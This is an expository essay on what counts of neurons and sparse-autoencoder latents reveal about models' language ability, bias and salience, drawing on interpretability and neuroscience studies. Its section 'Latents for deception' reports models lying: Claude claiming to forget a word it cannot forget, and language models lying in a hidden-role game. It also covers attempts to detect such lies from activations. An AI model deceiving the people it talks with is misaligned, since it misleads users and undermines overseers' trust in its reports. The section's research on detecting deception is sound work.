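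Related languages probably account for part of this. A neuron equally active in Danish, Swedish and Norwegian only has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, while one active only in Korean has an entropy of 0. A strict cut-off can therefore include the Korean neuron but exclude the Scandinavian one. A looser cut-off includes both and counts the Scandinavian neuron three times, once for each language. Even at 1%, 290 neurons count for both Swedish and Danish, well over half of either language's total. Korean has no close relative among the 21 languages, so a looser cut-off raises its count less.

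The 1% cut-off is arbitrary. When Tang and colleagues tried cut-offs up to 10% for French, the model's French got much worse as they switched off more neurons, so the neurons beyond the first 1% also matter.

### Correlating counts with reading scores

Gurgurov and colleagues publish the counts and the Belebele scores separately. Ranking the 21 languages on each gives these correlations:

| Model | Cut-off | All languages | Without English and Tibetan |
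|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | −0.54 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | −0.76 | −0.68 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 5% | −0.73 | −0.64 |

Every correlation is negative, so the models tend to read worse in the languages that have more neurons. If a high count were a sign of ability, the correlations would be positive. At 5%, the relation is fairly strong and doesn't depend on the two extreme languages. At 1%, leaving out those two languages removes most of the relation in Mistral-Nemo.

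A high count at the 5% cut-off is therefore some evidence that one of these models is weak in a language, but it doesn't show that having more neurons makes the model worse. Languages with little training text tend to have low scores, and their counts may be high because the model has learned fewer ways to handle them with the neurons it uses for other languages. The correlations also cover only two models and one test. The reading test is a quicker way to find out how well a model reads Maltese than counting neurons, and it doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

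The counts are also a poor guide to how easily the neurons can be used to control which language the model answers in. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1 answer in a chosen language by switching off the neurons for the language of the question and activating those for the target language. With the 5% cut-off, this worked well for Korean, which has few neurons by that measure, and less reliably for languages with little training text, which tend to have many.

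### Neurons that English shares

English has the lowest count in all of these models, even though the models are best at it. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, 2026) looked for the missing English neurons by sorting neurons into three groups. A *language-specific* neuron is often active in exactly one of ten languages, a *language-related* neuron in two to nine, and a *general* neuron in all ten. They studied a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained on math problems in those languages.

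| | Language-specific | Language-related |
|---|---|---|
| English | 46 | 603 |
| Average of the other nine | 613 | 2,006 |

Switching off the English neurons in both groups had almost no effect on the model's accuracy in English, while switching off the corresponding neurons for other languages seriously reduced its accuracy in those languages. Zhang and colleagues think that English relies on many neurons that nearly every other language also uses, so their method classifies those neurons as general and identifies few as specific to English.

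They also tracked each language's counts as the model improved, which avoids comparing one language with another. They trained the model to make its Chinese and German answers agree more closely with its English ones. Its average accuracy on a set of math problems in all ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. On average, Chinese and German each lost 37 language-specific neurons and gained 232 language-related ones. The languages they had not trained on changed similarly, losing an average of 36 and gaining 205.

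As the model got better at math in these languages, the number of language-specific neurons fell by about 6% and the other count rose by about 10%. A researcher who counted only language-specific neurons would have concluded that the model was losing ability or, on Tang and colleagues' explanation, that it now needed fewer neurons. The counts moved in opposite directions partly because the method selects a fixed 1% of neurons for the first two groups together, so more neurons in one group leave fewer for the other.

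### Counting neurons by their importance

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, used a rule that doesn't compare languages at all. For a neuron $N$ in a layer $T$ with input $h$, they measure how much the layer's output changes when they switch the neuron off:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert$$

where $T_{\setminus N}$ is the layer without the neuron. A neuron belongs to a language if its importance exceeds a threshold on every document in that language. The neuron that was active on 90% of English tokens and 60% of the others could then count as English, and as six other languages too. Zhao and colleagues also use "neuron" more broadly, for any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in the attention part of the network.

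Few neurons are specific to a language, but they matter a great deal. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on LLaMA-2, switching off these neurons, about 0.13% of the total, reduced the average score for summarizing texts in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.4. Switching off the same number of random neurons made no difference.

Zhao and colleagues found that English shared relatively few neurons with other languages, and inferred that English had a particularly large number of its own. This inference seems to contradict the other studies, but a small overlap is weak evidence of a large count, because two languages with 100 neurons each can share as small a fraction as two with 10,000 each.

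The rule may also have made the overlap too small. It counts a neuron only if the neuron is important on every document, and Zhao and colleagues used 180,000 English documents but only 20,000 Spanish ones. A neuron that is important on 99.999% of documents in either language has an 82% chance of passing all 20,000 Spanish documents but only a 17% chance of passing all 180,000 English ones. If they applied the rule literally, it would have left out many neurons that English shares with Spanish.

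In one of their own experiments, they switched off Vicuna's Spanish neurons in every layer except the first eight and the last two, then gave the model a reading test. Its Spanish score fell from 55.7 to 28.6, and its English score fell about as far, from 57.5 to 29.5. The model evidently uses many of the neurons on the Spanish list for English too. The neurons in the first eight layers were more specialized. Switching off the Chinese ones there lowered the model's Chinese score by about 11 points but did not lower its English score.

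Zhao and colleagues also improved Mistral 7B's performance in individual languages by training only the neurons on a language's list, using 400 documents. Average scores across four tests rose from 32.7 to 34.9 in Vietnamese and from 15.1 to 16.9 in Swahili. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no such effect. A model can therefore get better at a language through changes to the weights of the neurons it already uses, without using more of them.

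### Latents for each language

The latents of sparse autoencoders are usually more specific than neurons, so they might seem to avoid some of these problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted the entropy rule to autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Out of about 2 million latents, they found 540 specific to one of 15 languages, an average of 36 per language. Another 503 were specific to a group of languages.

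Andrylie and colleagues had to change the rule that Tang and colleagues used for neurons. Tang and colleagues set their minimum activity at the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which is about 50% of tokens for neurons in LLaMA-2. Most latents are almost always inactive, so the same percentile came to 0.07% of tokens, and nearly every latent would have passed. Andrylie and colleagues required a latent to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the passages in a language. Its activation rate in any other language could be at most half as high as in that one.

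The 98% requirement lowers the count for languages that the autoencoder represents with many specialised latents. In the last layer, for example, one English latent responds to conversation and storytelling, and another to formal, factual writing. Suppose an autoencoder had ten latents for different styles of English, each active in a third of English passages, and a single latent for Korean that was active in all Korean passages. The count would be zero for English and one for Korean. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in practice, because English dominates the training text of both the model and the autoencoder. A looser requirement might reverse the bias, since every English style with its own latent would then add to the count for English.

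The autoencoders were trained mainly on text in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Llama 3.2 also officially supports Thai and Hindi, but the autoencoders had much less opportunity to learn latents for them. A low count for Thai could therefore reflect the autoencoders' training more than the model's ability in Thai.

Unequal counts can also bias language identification. Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of a text by adding up how often each language's latents were active. This method worked almost as well as fastText, a standard program for the task, but they warn that it may favor languages with more latents, particularly in texts that mix two languages.

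### Why English has so few

The English count might be low because English shares its neurons with other languages, because English is easy for the model, or because of how the rule works.

Sharing has the most direct support. Removing the English neurons hardly affects English, and removing Spanish ones from the middle of Vicuna harms Spanish and English equally. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying English neurons consistently lowered accuracy on a reasoning test in other languages, and suggest that these neurons contribute to reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also translated each layer's activations into the words they most resembled. When the question was not in English, the middle layers' activations still mostly translated into English words.

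The second explanation, the marginal-return argument, is that English needs few neurons because the first ones reduce its loss quickly. None of these studies measures how a language's loss depends on the number of neurons available to it, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation. BLOOM's counts make it harder to believe that difficulty determines the numbers in general, because Indonesian, with 2,823 neurons, would have to be much harder for the model than Vietnamese or Chinese.

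The third explanation is compatible with the first. If English shares its neurons with other languages, the entropy rule will give it a low count. The rule alone also explains why Chinese and Maltese change places as the cut-off moves. A difference in the model's ability couldn't explain this, because the model is the same at every cut-off.

To separate the explanations further, researchers could rank a model's neurons by their importance to each language, using the same number of documents for each, and then keep only the top 1,000 active, then the top 10,000, and so on. If English is easy, the model's performance should recover with fewer neurons in English than in Indonesian. If English mainly shares its neurons with other languages, it may need just as many, but those neurons should also rank high for the other languages.

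Training two small models on the same languages, with the amounts of English and Indonesian text swapped, would show whether English has a low count because of the language itself or because it dominates the training text. Tibetan has the highest count in Llama-3.1, and the most useful comparison for it is a copy of the model with random weights. If many neurons in the untrained copy also count as Tibetan, much of the Tibetan count in Llama-3.1 comes from the language's unusual alphabet.

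## Counts and bias: regions, people and sensitive topics

A network can contain less information about one group than about others (coverage), link a group with something harmful (association), or treat people worse because they belong to a group (treatment). A model can have any one of these biases without the others. A unit count is most directly relevant to coverage. The fullest early attempt to use a count to assess coverage looked at how the image-and-text model CLIP represents different parts of the world.

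### Region neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined a late layer on the image side of four versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet. They found neurons that each respond to a particular region in many forms, including place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces. On an unlabeled world map, these neurons respond to the right part. Some cover a whole hemisphere, and one covers only the West Coast of the United States.

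To estimate how many region neurons there were, Goh and colleagues turned English words into images and found the five words that activated each neuron most. In the version they studied most closely, all five were explicitly geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer. This rule misses a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey" and a Germany neuron that responds to "volkswagen". They also grouped neurons by how many of the five words were geographic and estimated what share of each group was regional. A conservative definition gave about 4% of the layer's roughly 2,560 neurons, or about 100, and a liberal one gave as much as 8%, or about 200.

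About 4% of the region neurons were for Africa, which has 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people by the researchers' figures. On the conservative definition, that 4% is only four of about 102 region neurons, and the researchers describe only three in any detail. One neuron more or less would change the figure by a percentage point. If neurons for Africa form independently and at random, a count of four is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from one to ten. That range rules out a long-run share of 15% or 20%, but not 8%.

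Whether four is too few depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Africa's share | Expected neurons out of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 20% | 20 |
| Population | 15% | 15 |
| Captions that mention a place | 3.8% | 4 |

The last row comes from *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to, using captioned pictures of 20 common things such as houses and flags. The pictures came from three large public collections of the same kind as CLIP's training data, which is private and so couldn't be measured. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures they could match to a country.

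CLIP has about as many neurons for Africa as you would expect from the captions in its training data. The model may still be biased, but this suggests that the skew came from the data and that training didn't make it much worse. Captions are a sensible benchmark for measuring what training added, but population is more relevant to whether CLIP will work as well for Nigerians as for Canadians.

The caption benchmark also varies by language. South American countries make up 1.8% of the English captions but 26.4% of the Spanish ones, and CLIP's developers filtered its data to keep English. Basu and colleagues also found that countries with more pictures have only somewhat more varied pictures. If the number of neurons depends on variety as well as frequency, a country's share of captions will not exactly predict its share of neurons, even in a network that adds no skew of its own.

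### Countries and people without a neuron

The count also varies between versions of CLIP. All have an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom, even though it is one of the three countries that dominate the captions in similar data. In those versions, a Europe neuron seems to cover it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the outcome varies more for places that belong to a natural larger group, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent. Africa has several neurons in some versions and one in others, so someone comparing two versions could conclude that one had three times the coverage.

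A general neuron may also be inactive when a narrower one is active, much as general latents are in feature absorption. The neuron for the United States as a whole mostly doesn't respond to the names of American cities. Neurons such as the one for the West Coast respond instead, so a test that used only city names could miss the general neuron.

Donald Trump is the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every version. They think a person's chance of getting a neuron depends on how often the person appears in the data and how strongly people react to them. The data dates from 2019, and they suspect data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too. Similarly, neurons in patients' brains respond more often to pictures that are personally relevant to the patient, though in the model the relevance is to people who post on the internet.

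Having a Trump neuron doesn't show whether the model is for or against him. The researchers labeled about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees. Over 90% of those that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. The neuron responded weakly to Mike Pence, his vice president, and its activity fell well below zero for Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. These responses are at least clues to what the model associates with Trump, which counting the neuron would not reveal.

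Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that CLIP doesn't represent a concept just because it has no neuron for it. CLIP recognizes most people through combinations of neurons, and the researchers say that the small number of Africa neurons doesn't mean it fails to represent individual African countries. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighborhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The city also didn't seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city".

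Testing how well a model recognizes things from different places measures its coverage better than counting neurons does. Basu and colleagues cite a study that did this and found that CLIP and similar models perform worse on pictures from lower-income places, a result that doesn't depend on how many neurons the model has for Africa.

### People and plants in an image classifier

Another count led researchers to suspect bias in the training data. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories. They found the parts of each picture that mattered most to the network's answer. For each broad concept, they then trained a simple classifier to recognize it from a layer's activations at those places. They scored each neuron by its *Shapley value*, a game-theory measure of how much one member contributes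 to a team. Here it is the average change in the classifier's answer when the neuron is added to a random selection of other neurons.

In one 768-neuron layer of the network Inception v3, 711 neurons scored above zero for "animal", 615 for "person" and 387 for "plant". Wang and colleagues suggest that the low number for plants may reflect a bias in the training data, which has few plant categories and few pictures of plants.

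The number of ImageNet categories can't explain the number of neurons for people. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) counts 398 animal categories, while *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) counts only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Animals have 133 times as many categories as people but only 16% more neurons. The number of plant categories depends on whether fruit and vegetables are included. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) puts food, plants and fungi together in a group of 63. If at least three of those are plants, and neurons were proportional to categories, plants would have at least as many neurons as people.

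Frequency is a better explanation, because people often appear in pictures labeled as something else. Yang and colleagues found a face in 17% of all ImageNet pictures, including 59% of clothing pictures and 48% of musical instrument pictures. The network therefore encounters people far more often than you would expect from the labels. But grass and trees also appear behind many animals, and a count of faces can't show whether people are more common than plants.

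The breadth of a concept may also affect its count. "Animal" covers categories from trilobites to huskies, so neurons for fur, scales and wings can all contribute. The three categories of people have little in common besides showing people. A neuron that responds to water could count toward "person" because it helps to identify a scuba diver, and one that responds to a white dress could count because it helps to identify a wedding.

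The counts also include too many neurons to show how much of the layer encodes each concept. The two counts, 711 and 615, add up to 1,326, but the layer has only 768 neurons, so at least 558 must be counted for both animals and people. The published formula adds up the absolute size of a neuron's effects at different places. If a neuron raises the classifier's answer by 0.01 at one place and lowers it by 0.01 at another, its average score is 0.01 instead of zero, so chance variation can make an irrelevant neuron look relevant. Wang and colleagues say that the scores can't give the exact number of neurons responsible for a concept.

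One of their experiments suggests that most of the 711 animal neurons add little. They used the highest-scoring neurons in the same layer to locate birds in photographs. With the top 10%, or 77 neurons, they located 49.0% of the birds correctly. With the top 20%, or about 150 neurons, they located 55.8%, and with the top 80%, or about 600, they located 56.2%.

To test the explanation based on data, researchers could train one network on 6,000 pictures of a single plant and another on 100 pictures each of 60 plants, keeping everything else the same. If only the number of pictures mattered, the two networks should have similar counts for "plant". Yang and colleagues made a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, which would allow a similar test for people. Networks trained and tested on it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so a network can evidently classify images well without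 visible faces, however many neurons contribute to "person".

### Skewed associations

A single unit can carry a harmful association, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean less bias. OpenAI reports a Middle East neuron in CLIP that is associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. Ten more Middle East neurons might improve CLIP's coverage of the region, but they wouldn't remove the association with terrorism, which is the most serious problem.

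Goh and colleagues turned words into images and recorded the activity of the whole layer, not just that one neuron, for each word. They then compared the results by cosine similarity. The similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, the highest they found for any word that didn't contain "terror".

They first had to subtract the average activity for 10,000 English words. Without this step, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, because every image showed black letters on a white background. In a simplified example, suppose two words produce the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first number reflects the black letters. Their similarity is 100/101, or 0.99. If the average word produces (10, 0, 0), subtracting that average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the similarity is zero. A high similarity is evidence of an association only if it is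 higher than the similarity between comparable words.

The next step is to find out whether the model uses the association. Goh and colleagues traced which image neurons contribute to captions such as "I am feeling pressured". A neuron for Asian culture was among the contributors to "pressured", and a neuron for LGBT symbols was among those for "accepted". For each combination they published, they took the neuron that contributed most, artificially raised its activity on a blank image, and confirmed that the image then matched the emotion word better. This is evidence that at least those neurons have a causal effect on captions.

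Latents raise the same problem of interpretation. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to discussions of gender imbalance in professions, such as a remark that most nurses are women. When they asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse, it normally used both "he" and "she". When they held the latent at five times its highest observed activity, the model used "she" and explained that nursing had historically been a female profession.

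It's unclear whether this latent is evidence of bias. A model must represent stereotypes to criticize them, but the same representation can make its answers more stereotyped. Goh and colleagues make a similar point about a CLIP neuron for hateful content, which could help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. They treat neurons for sensitive topics as a sign of possible bias rather than proof of it. That seems right to me, and researchers can use lists of such neurons to decide what to test.

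### Neurons that tilt an answer

Tests of treatment look at what the model does. The *Bias Benchmark for Question Answering*, or BBQ, describes a situation involving two people from different groups and asks a question about them, such as which of them is bad with technology. In the ambiguous cases, the description doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The bias score is

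$$s = (1-\text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}-1\right)$$

where $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of answers that fit the stereotype and $n_{\text{not unknown}}$ is the number of times the model picks one of the two people. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 40 of 100 questions and picks the stereotyped person in 45 of the other 60. Its score is 0.6 × (90/60 − 1), or 0.30. If it had picked the stereotyped person in 30 of the 60, its score would be zero.

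In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) used this test to compare two ways of finding neurons responsible for bias. They studied three chat models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and seven kinds of bias, including gender, religion and disability.

Their first method adapts the entropy rule that Tang and colleagues used for languages. It looks for neurons that are active on stereotyped sentences about one kind of group but not on others or on sentences from Wikipedia. The second looks for neurons that affect the answer. The researchers gave the model a sentence with a blank, such as one about who is always too sensitive, and measured the gap between the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to the gap:

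$$\frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\,(P_{\text{women}}-P_{\text{men}})}{\partial w}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{m}w}$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's normal activity. The formula raises the activity from zero to $w$ in $m$ steps and adds up the changes in the gap. If $w$ is 2 and the gap grows by an average of 0.03 per unit of activity, the neuron contributes 0.06 to the gap.

Gamboa and colleagues set the activity of the selected neurons to zero and measured the bias score again:

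| Model | Original score | Without neurons chosen by activity | Without neurons chosen by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The neurons that responded selectively to stereotypes had little influence on stereotyped answers in two of the models. One reason may be that Wikipedia differs from the stereotyped sentences in style as well as content, as the researchers acknowledge. The first method could therefore have picked out neurons that respond to short, informal sentences.

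The researchers compared different kinds of bias, and different languages, by taking the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each and measuring how many neurons the lists shared. The counts are therefore equal by design. In Llama, the English and Chinese lists shared 31% of their neurons, while two random lists of 500 would share less than one neuron on average. Lists for different kinds of bias overlapped even more, by up to 81% in Gemma.

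They infer that gender, nationality and social class are central to how the models represent bias in general, because the lists for these three tended to overlap most with the others. The evidence for gender is mixed, since its list had the lowest average overlap of all seven in Gemma. Some shared neurons may also be unrelated to bias. Every list came from the same kind of fill-in-the-blank question, so a neuron that helps the model choose between two words for groups of people could appear on all of them. Running the search on harmless choices, such as "cats" or "dogs", would show how much overlap the format produces.

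Silencing the neurons also lowered the models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, by 1.5 percentage points in Olmo, 4.4 in Gemma and 10.3 in Llama, where the bias score had improved most. A damaged model that picked one of the two people at random would also have a bias score near zero, so some of Llama's improvement could be due to damage. Distinguishing damage from a real reduction in bias would require knowing how often the model correctly answered "unknown".

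### Latents for deception

A model with many latents for deception or power-seeking isn't necessarily deceptive or power-seeking, just as a model with many bias neurons isn't necessarily biased, though the stakes of getting this wrong are higher. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, hiding one's strength and sudden betrayal. They don't think the existence of these latents should change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. The model learned from text full of stories about betrayal, so it would be surprising if it had no way to represent the idea. The number of latents may also partly reflect how the autoencoder happened to divide the topic.

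The researchers think it is more informative to study when such latents are active and what they do. In one test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it said that it had, although it can't do this. Just before the false answer, a latent for internal conflict was active. When they set this latent to twice its highest observed activity, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Neither latent is about deception, so a search for latents labeled "deception" would have missed both.

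A latent's activity can also be misread. Questions about Claude itself activated latents for dangerous AI, but the model may use these to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless. Forcing a latent's activity to several times its normal maximum shows what the latent can cause, but the model may never behave that way in ordinary use.

Later audits of deception latents have also relied on the latents' activity and causal effects, not their number. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models in a game where the model secretly leads one side and other players ask which side it is on. Lying helps it win, and every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, a latent for secrecy was reliably active during the lies. Four other latents, with labels such as "deception and betrayal", were inactive during most of the lies.

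DeLeeuw and colleagues then turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. By contrast, turning down latents for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas. The deception labels may describe text *about* deception, which a lie such as "I am a Snail" usually isn't. The result is a clear case of many latents with the right label giving no control over the behavior, though the researchers call their findings preliminary and some models played only a few games.

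The same team had more success when it ignored the labels. It gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared the activity of the model's latents when it made the trade and when it refused. The overall pattern of activity separated the two groups, but the latents that differed most were for things like securities regulation and quantities in tables. These differences may reflect the wording of the prompts more than any decision to break the law.

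*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also selected latents by their activity. It compared the same statements under instructions to answer truthfully and to deceive, and picked the two latents in each layer whose activity differed most. Some were active almost only under one kind of instruction. They could be useful for detecting such instructions, but a model can also lie without being told to. Picking two latents per layer was the study's choice, so it doesn't show how many are involved.

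Raw activations may be a better place than latents to look for signs of lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect several kinds of lies in Gemma 2 27B, using either the model's raw activations or the latents of a sparse autoencoder at the same layer. The classifiers that used latents generally did no better and often did slightly worse. A developer who wants to know whether a model is lying can therefore train a detector on its raw activations and test it on known lies, without deciding which latents are about deception or how many there are.

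## Counts and salience: redundancy and the effect of removing units

A concept encoded by 1,000 units isn't necessarily more salient than one encoded by ten, and doesn't necessarily have more influence on a model's output. Units can repeat each other's information, and a unit can be active without affecting the output. Neuroscientists encountered the problem of redundancy when they asked why animals don't perceive far more than their individual neurons can detect.

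### Why a thousand neurons can be little better than a hundred

A single neuron can often signal a subtle change in a stimulus about as reliably as a trained observer can report it. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, found this puzzling because the observer has many such neurons, and averaging over them should cancel the *noise*, the variation in each neuron's response from one presentation of a stimulus to the next. But when they recorded pairs of neurons at the same time, the two tended to fire more or less than usual on the same presentations, with an average correlation of 0.12.

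Even such a weak correlation matters a great deal. Suppose that each of $N$ neurons responds more strongly to stimulus A than to stimulus B by an amount $m$, that its noise has a standard deviation of $s$, and that the noise of any two neurons has a correlation of $r$. An observer who adds up the responses can tell A from B with a sensitivity $d'$, given by

$$d'^2 = \frac{N m^2}{s^2\,(1 + (N-1)\,r)}$$

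Here $d'$ is the gap between the average totals for A and B, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Part of each neuron's noise, a fraction $r$ of its variance, is common to all the neurons, and the rest is its own. Averaging removes the neurons' own noise but leaves the common part, so $d'^2$ can't exceed $m^2/(s^2 r)$. If $m = s$ and $r = 0.1$, that ceiling is 10:

| Neurons | $d'^2$ with independent noise | $d'^2$ with a correlation of 0.1 | Correct answers with a correlation of 0.1 |
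|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 69.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 87.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 94.2% |

The last column assumes that A and B are equally likely and that the totals are normally distributed. Ten independent neurons distinguish A from B at least as well as any number of correlated ones. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, note that the correlation begins to dominate at around $1/r$ neurons, which is ten here. Adding one neuron to a group of 100 raises $d'^2$ by less than 0.01, whereas it would raise it by 1 if the noise were independent.

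Some correlations impose no ceiling. The common noise in the example does impose one, because it raises or lowers all the responses together, as a change of stimulus does. If half the neurons preferred A and the other half preferred B, an observer could cancel the common noise by subtracting one half's total from the other's. With 100 neurons, $d'^2$ would then be 111, slightly higher than with independent noise.

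Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, found that only *differential correlations* limit information. In these, the noise in two neurons varies together in proportion to the product of the slopes of their responses to the stimulus. Such noise looks exactly like a change in the stimulus, so adding neurons can't remove it. According to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, one likely source is the noise that the cortex inherits from the smaller number of neurons that supply its input. Differential correlations are probably very small and hard to detect among correlations that don't limit information.

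Researchers disagree about whether the information carried by real neural populations has a ceiling. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, reported signs of one. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, found none in recordings from five mice looking at stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. Each recording covered about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in the visual cortex. In one mouse, ten times as many neurons would carry about 3.3 times as much information about the tilt. Averages for all five mice, corrected for the limited number of trials, imply about five times as much. The 2026 paper's finding of no ceiling extrapolates beyond the neurons recorded, but with or without a ceiling, ten times as many neurons carry less than ten times as much information.

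The neurons that are most informative individually may not make the best group. *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* compared neurons that are suppressed by large stimuli with neurons that aren't. The unsuppressed neurons were individually more informative about large stimuli, but their correlations limited them more as a group, although the difference in correlations was not quite statistically significant.

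### Noise in a network that always gives the same answer

A trained artificial network normally produces the same activations every time it processes the same input, so it has no noise in the sense of variation between repetitions, and the formula doesn't limit it directly. But Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke point out that noise in the brain may itself come from deterministic processes, such as responses to something other than the stimulus. In a network, everything about a text apart from the concept can act as noise in this way. If a hundred neurons respond both to French and to formal writing, formality is noise they all share when someone uses their total activity to tell whether a text is French. The correlation $r$ can then be measured across texts in the same language, and the formula applies to the total.

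Later layers can do more than add up activations, though. If one neuron's activation is twice the amount of French plus the amount of formality, and another's is the sum of the two, subtracting the second from the first leaves only French. Without random noise, even a slight difference in how neurons weight two properties can be enough to separate them. So even if the formula shows that more neurons add little to a simple total, the network may still be able to extract more from them.

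Replacing a neuron with 100 copies of itself adds no information to a network, but it can increase the neuron's influence. If every copy keeps the original's outgoing weights, the next layer receives a signal 100 times as strong. To measure influence, researchers have to intervene on the network, usually by removing units.

### Do selective units matter more?

If the most selective units were the most important, removing them should do the most harm. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this in three image classifiers. They scored each unit's selectivity as

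$$\frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

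In a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

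Morcos and colleagues also question a result that seems to support counting units. Bau and colleagues, who introduced Network Dissection, found that networks with more concept-selective units did better on a dataset of human actions. But these networks also differed in depth and total number of units. If a fixed share of units is selective, a larger network will have more selective units, regardless of why it is more accurate.

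Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that large losses in single classes barely show in overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. When all classes are equally common, a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls halved accuracy on the waterfall class.

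With 365 classes, some will do worse by chance whichever unit is removed, so looking only at the worst-affected class exaggerates the unit's effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the layer's activations, and the largest drops in class accuracy were smaller than when they removed units. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class correctly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy for 38% of units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

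Both teams agree that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. For salience, the losses in individual classes are more relevant, because a bed detector can affect results only on pictures where it matters whether there is a bed. Removing just the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units made hardly any difference.

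### Changing selectivity during training

Removing a unit from a trained network shows whether the network relies on it, but not whether the network had to develop such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead changed how selective units became during training by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized average selectivity. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

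A moderate penalty on class selectivity raised one network's accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet from 51.6% to 53.6%, while its average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At a selectivity of 0.12, its accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks. A count of class-selective units in the first network would therefore probably have fallen as its accuracy rose.

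Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty also made the most selective combinations of units less selective, although these remained more selective than individual units. They searched for these combinations because the networks might have kept the same selectivity in them, where the penalty did not apply.

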